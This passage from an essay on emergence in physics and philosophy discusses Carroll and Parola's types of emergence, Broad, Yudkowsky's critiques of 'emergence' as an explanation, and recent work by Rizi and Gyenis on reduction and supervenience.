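Within Type 1, Carroll and Parola replace the vague idea of surprise with the length of the shortest program that specifies the grouping. The program for the Earth's centre of mass needs only a simple formula, while the program for a glider, a pattern that travels across the Game of Life, more or less has to list the cells.

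Type 3 corresponds to strong emergence. Carroll and Parola write the change in a particle's state as the sum of three terms: one for the particle itself, one for the particles it interacts with, and a new one of the form

σ × (influence of the new higher-level variables).

The factor σ depends on the state of the entire system. It is zero when a few particles collide in an accelerator, but it might be nonzero when atoms form a brain. The usual laws would then be accurate in every particle experiment and still fail in people. Nobody has measured a nonzero σ, and Carroll and Parola see no reason in physics to expect one and many reasons to doubt it. For example, a theory of this kind would have to remain stable and respect the conservation laws at least as well as experiments require.

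Carroll and Parola also allow a σ in Type 2, where the extra influence depends only on the particles. This is close to what Broad believed about salt. The physical state would still determine everything, but no one could learn the complete law from small systems. They classify Type 2 as weak emergence, since the lower level fixes the higher one. Broad would have called it emergence in the full sense, because his archangel would still need a sample. So two people could agree on all the facts about such a world and still disagree about whether it contained strong emergence.

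### Levels in the map

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, denies that nature has levels. In "Reductionism" (2008) he described a man, apparently a former naval gunner, who thought that relativity would give the wrong path for an artillery shell because shells obey Newton's laws. In fact relativity gives a slightly better answer but takes much longer to calculate. Yudkowsky thinks that people make the same mistake when they treat the levels in their models as levels in nature. Engineers use separate models for a Boeing 747 and for the air flowing over its wings because no computer could follow every particle. In his view, the aircraft itself obeys one set of laws, which contain no extra entities for wings or lift.

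This account explains well why useful higher-level models are not evidence for higher-level forces. It does not rule out such forces, since someone who believes in σ thinks the territory itself has a special rule for brains. The case against σ depends on evidence like Carroll's. Levels also depend partly on the territory, since whether one can predict the flight of a 747 from its speed, weight and shape, without knowing where its atoms are, is a fact about the aircraft and the air. Carroll and Parola make a similar point when they follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett in calling such patterns real.

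In "The Futility of Emergence" (2007), Yudkowsky complained that calling intelligence an emergent phenomenon explains nothing. The label allows no new predictions, and replacing "emergent" with "magical" would lose no information. He did not object to saying that one thing arises from another, as long as someone then explains how. His complaint is justified when people use the word as an explanation by itself. It does not apply to the renormalization group's account of universality, or to Broad, whose theory implied that nobody would ever calculate a chemical bond.

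Recent writers still disagree about how much reductionists can claim. Rizi (2025), in *What is emergence, after all?*, considers strong emergence philosophically problematic but writes that financial crashes "cannot be derived by reduction alone". Rizi's reason is that a theory uniting quantum mechanics and gravity would not immediately explain why markets crash. That is true, and Weinberg would have agreed. But Rizi also says that social systems obey physical laws and that deriving their behaviour may be computationally intractable, which is a practical obstacle.

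Gyenis (2025), in *Empirical structure physicalism and realism, Hempel's dilemma, and an optimistic meta-induction*, defends a precise form of the claim that physics determines higher-level descriptions. All regions of space and time can be grouped by whether physics describes them in the same way, as far as anyone can observe, and grouped again by their economic descriptions. Economics supervenes on physics if every physical group falls within a single economic group. An economic group can contain several physical groups, so the claim is compatible with multiple realizability.

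Gyenis is responding to a dilemma named after the philosopher Carl Hempel. If "physics" means present-day physics, it is probably incomplete, and if it means future physics, nobody knows what it will contain. The same ambiguity affects strong emergence. If experimenters found a force that acts only in brains, physicists would probably count it as part of physics, and a reductionist could then say that physics had explained the brain. Gyenis avoids this by claiming that the special sciences supervene on *current* physics, even if it is incomplete. To extend the claim to future physics, Gyenis argues from the historical record that later theories preserve the observable distinctions found in earlier ones. A force found only in brains would refute the claim about current physics if two people had different thoughts even though current physics described their brains identically.
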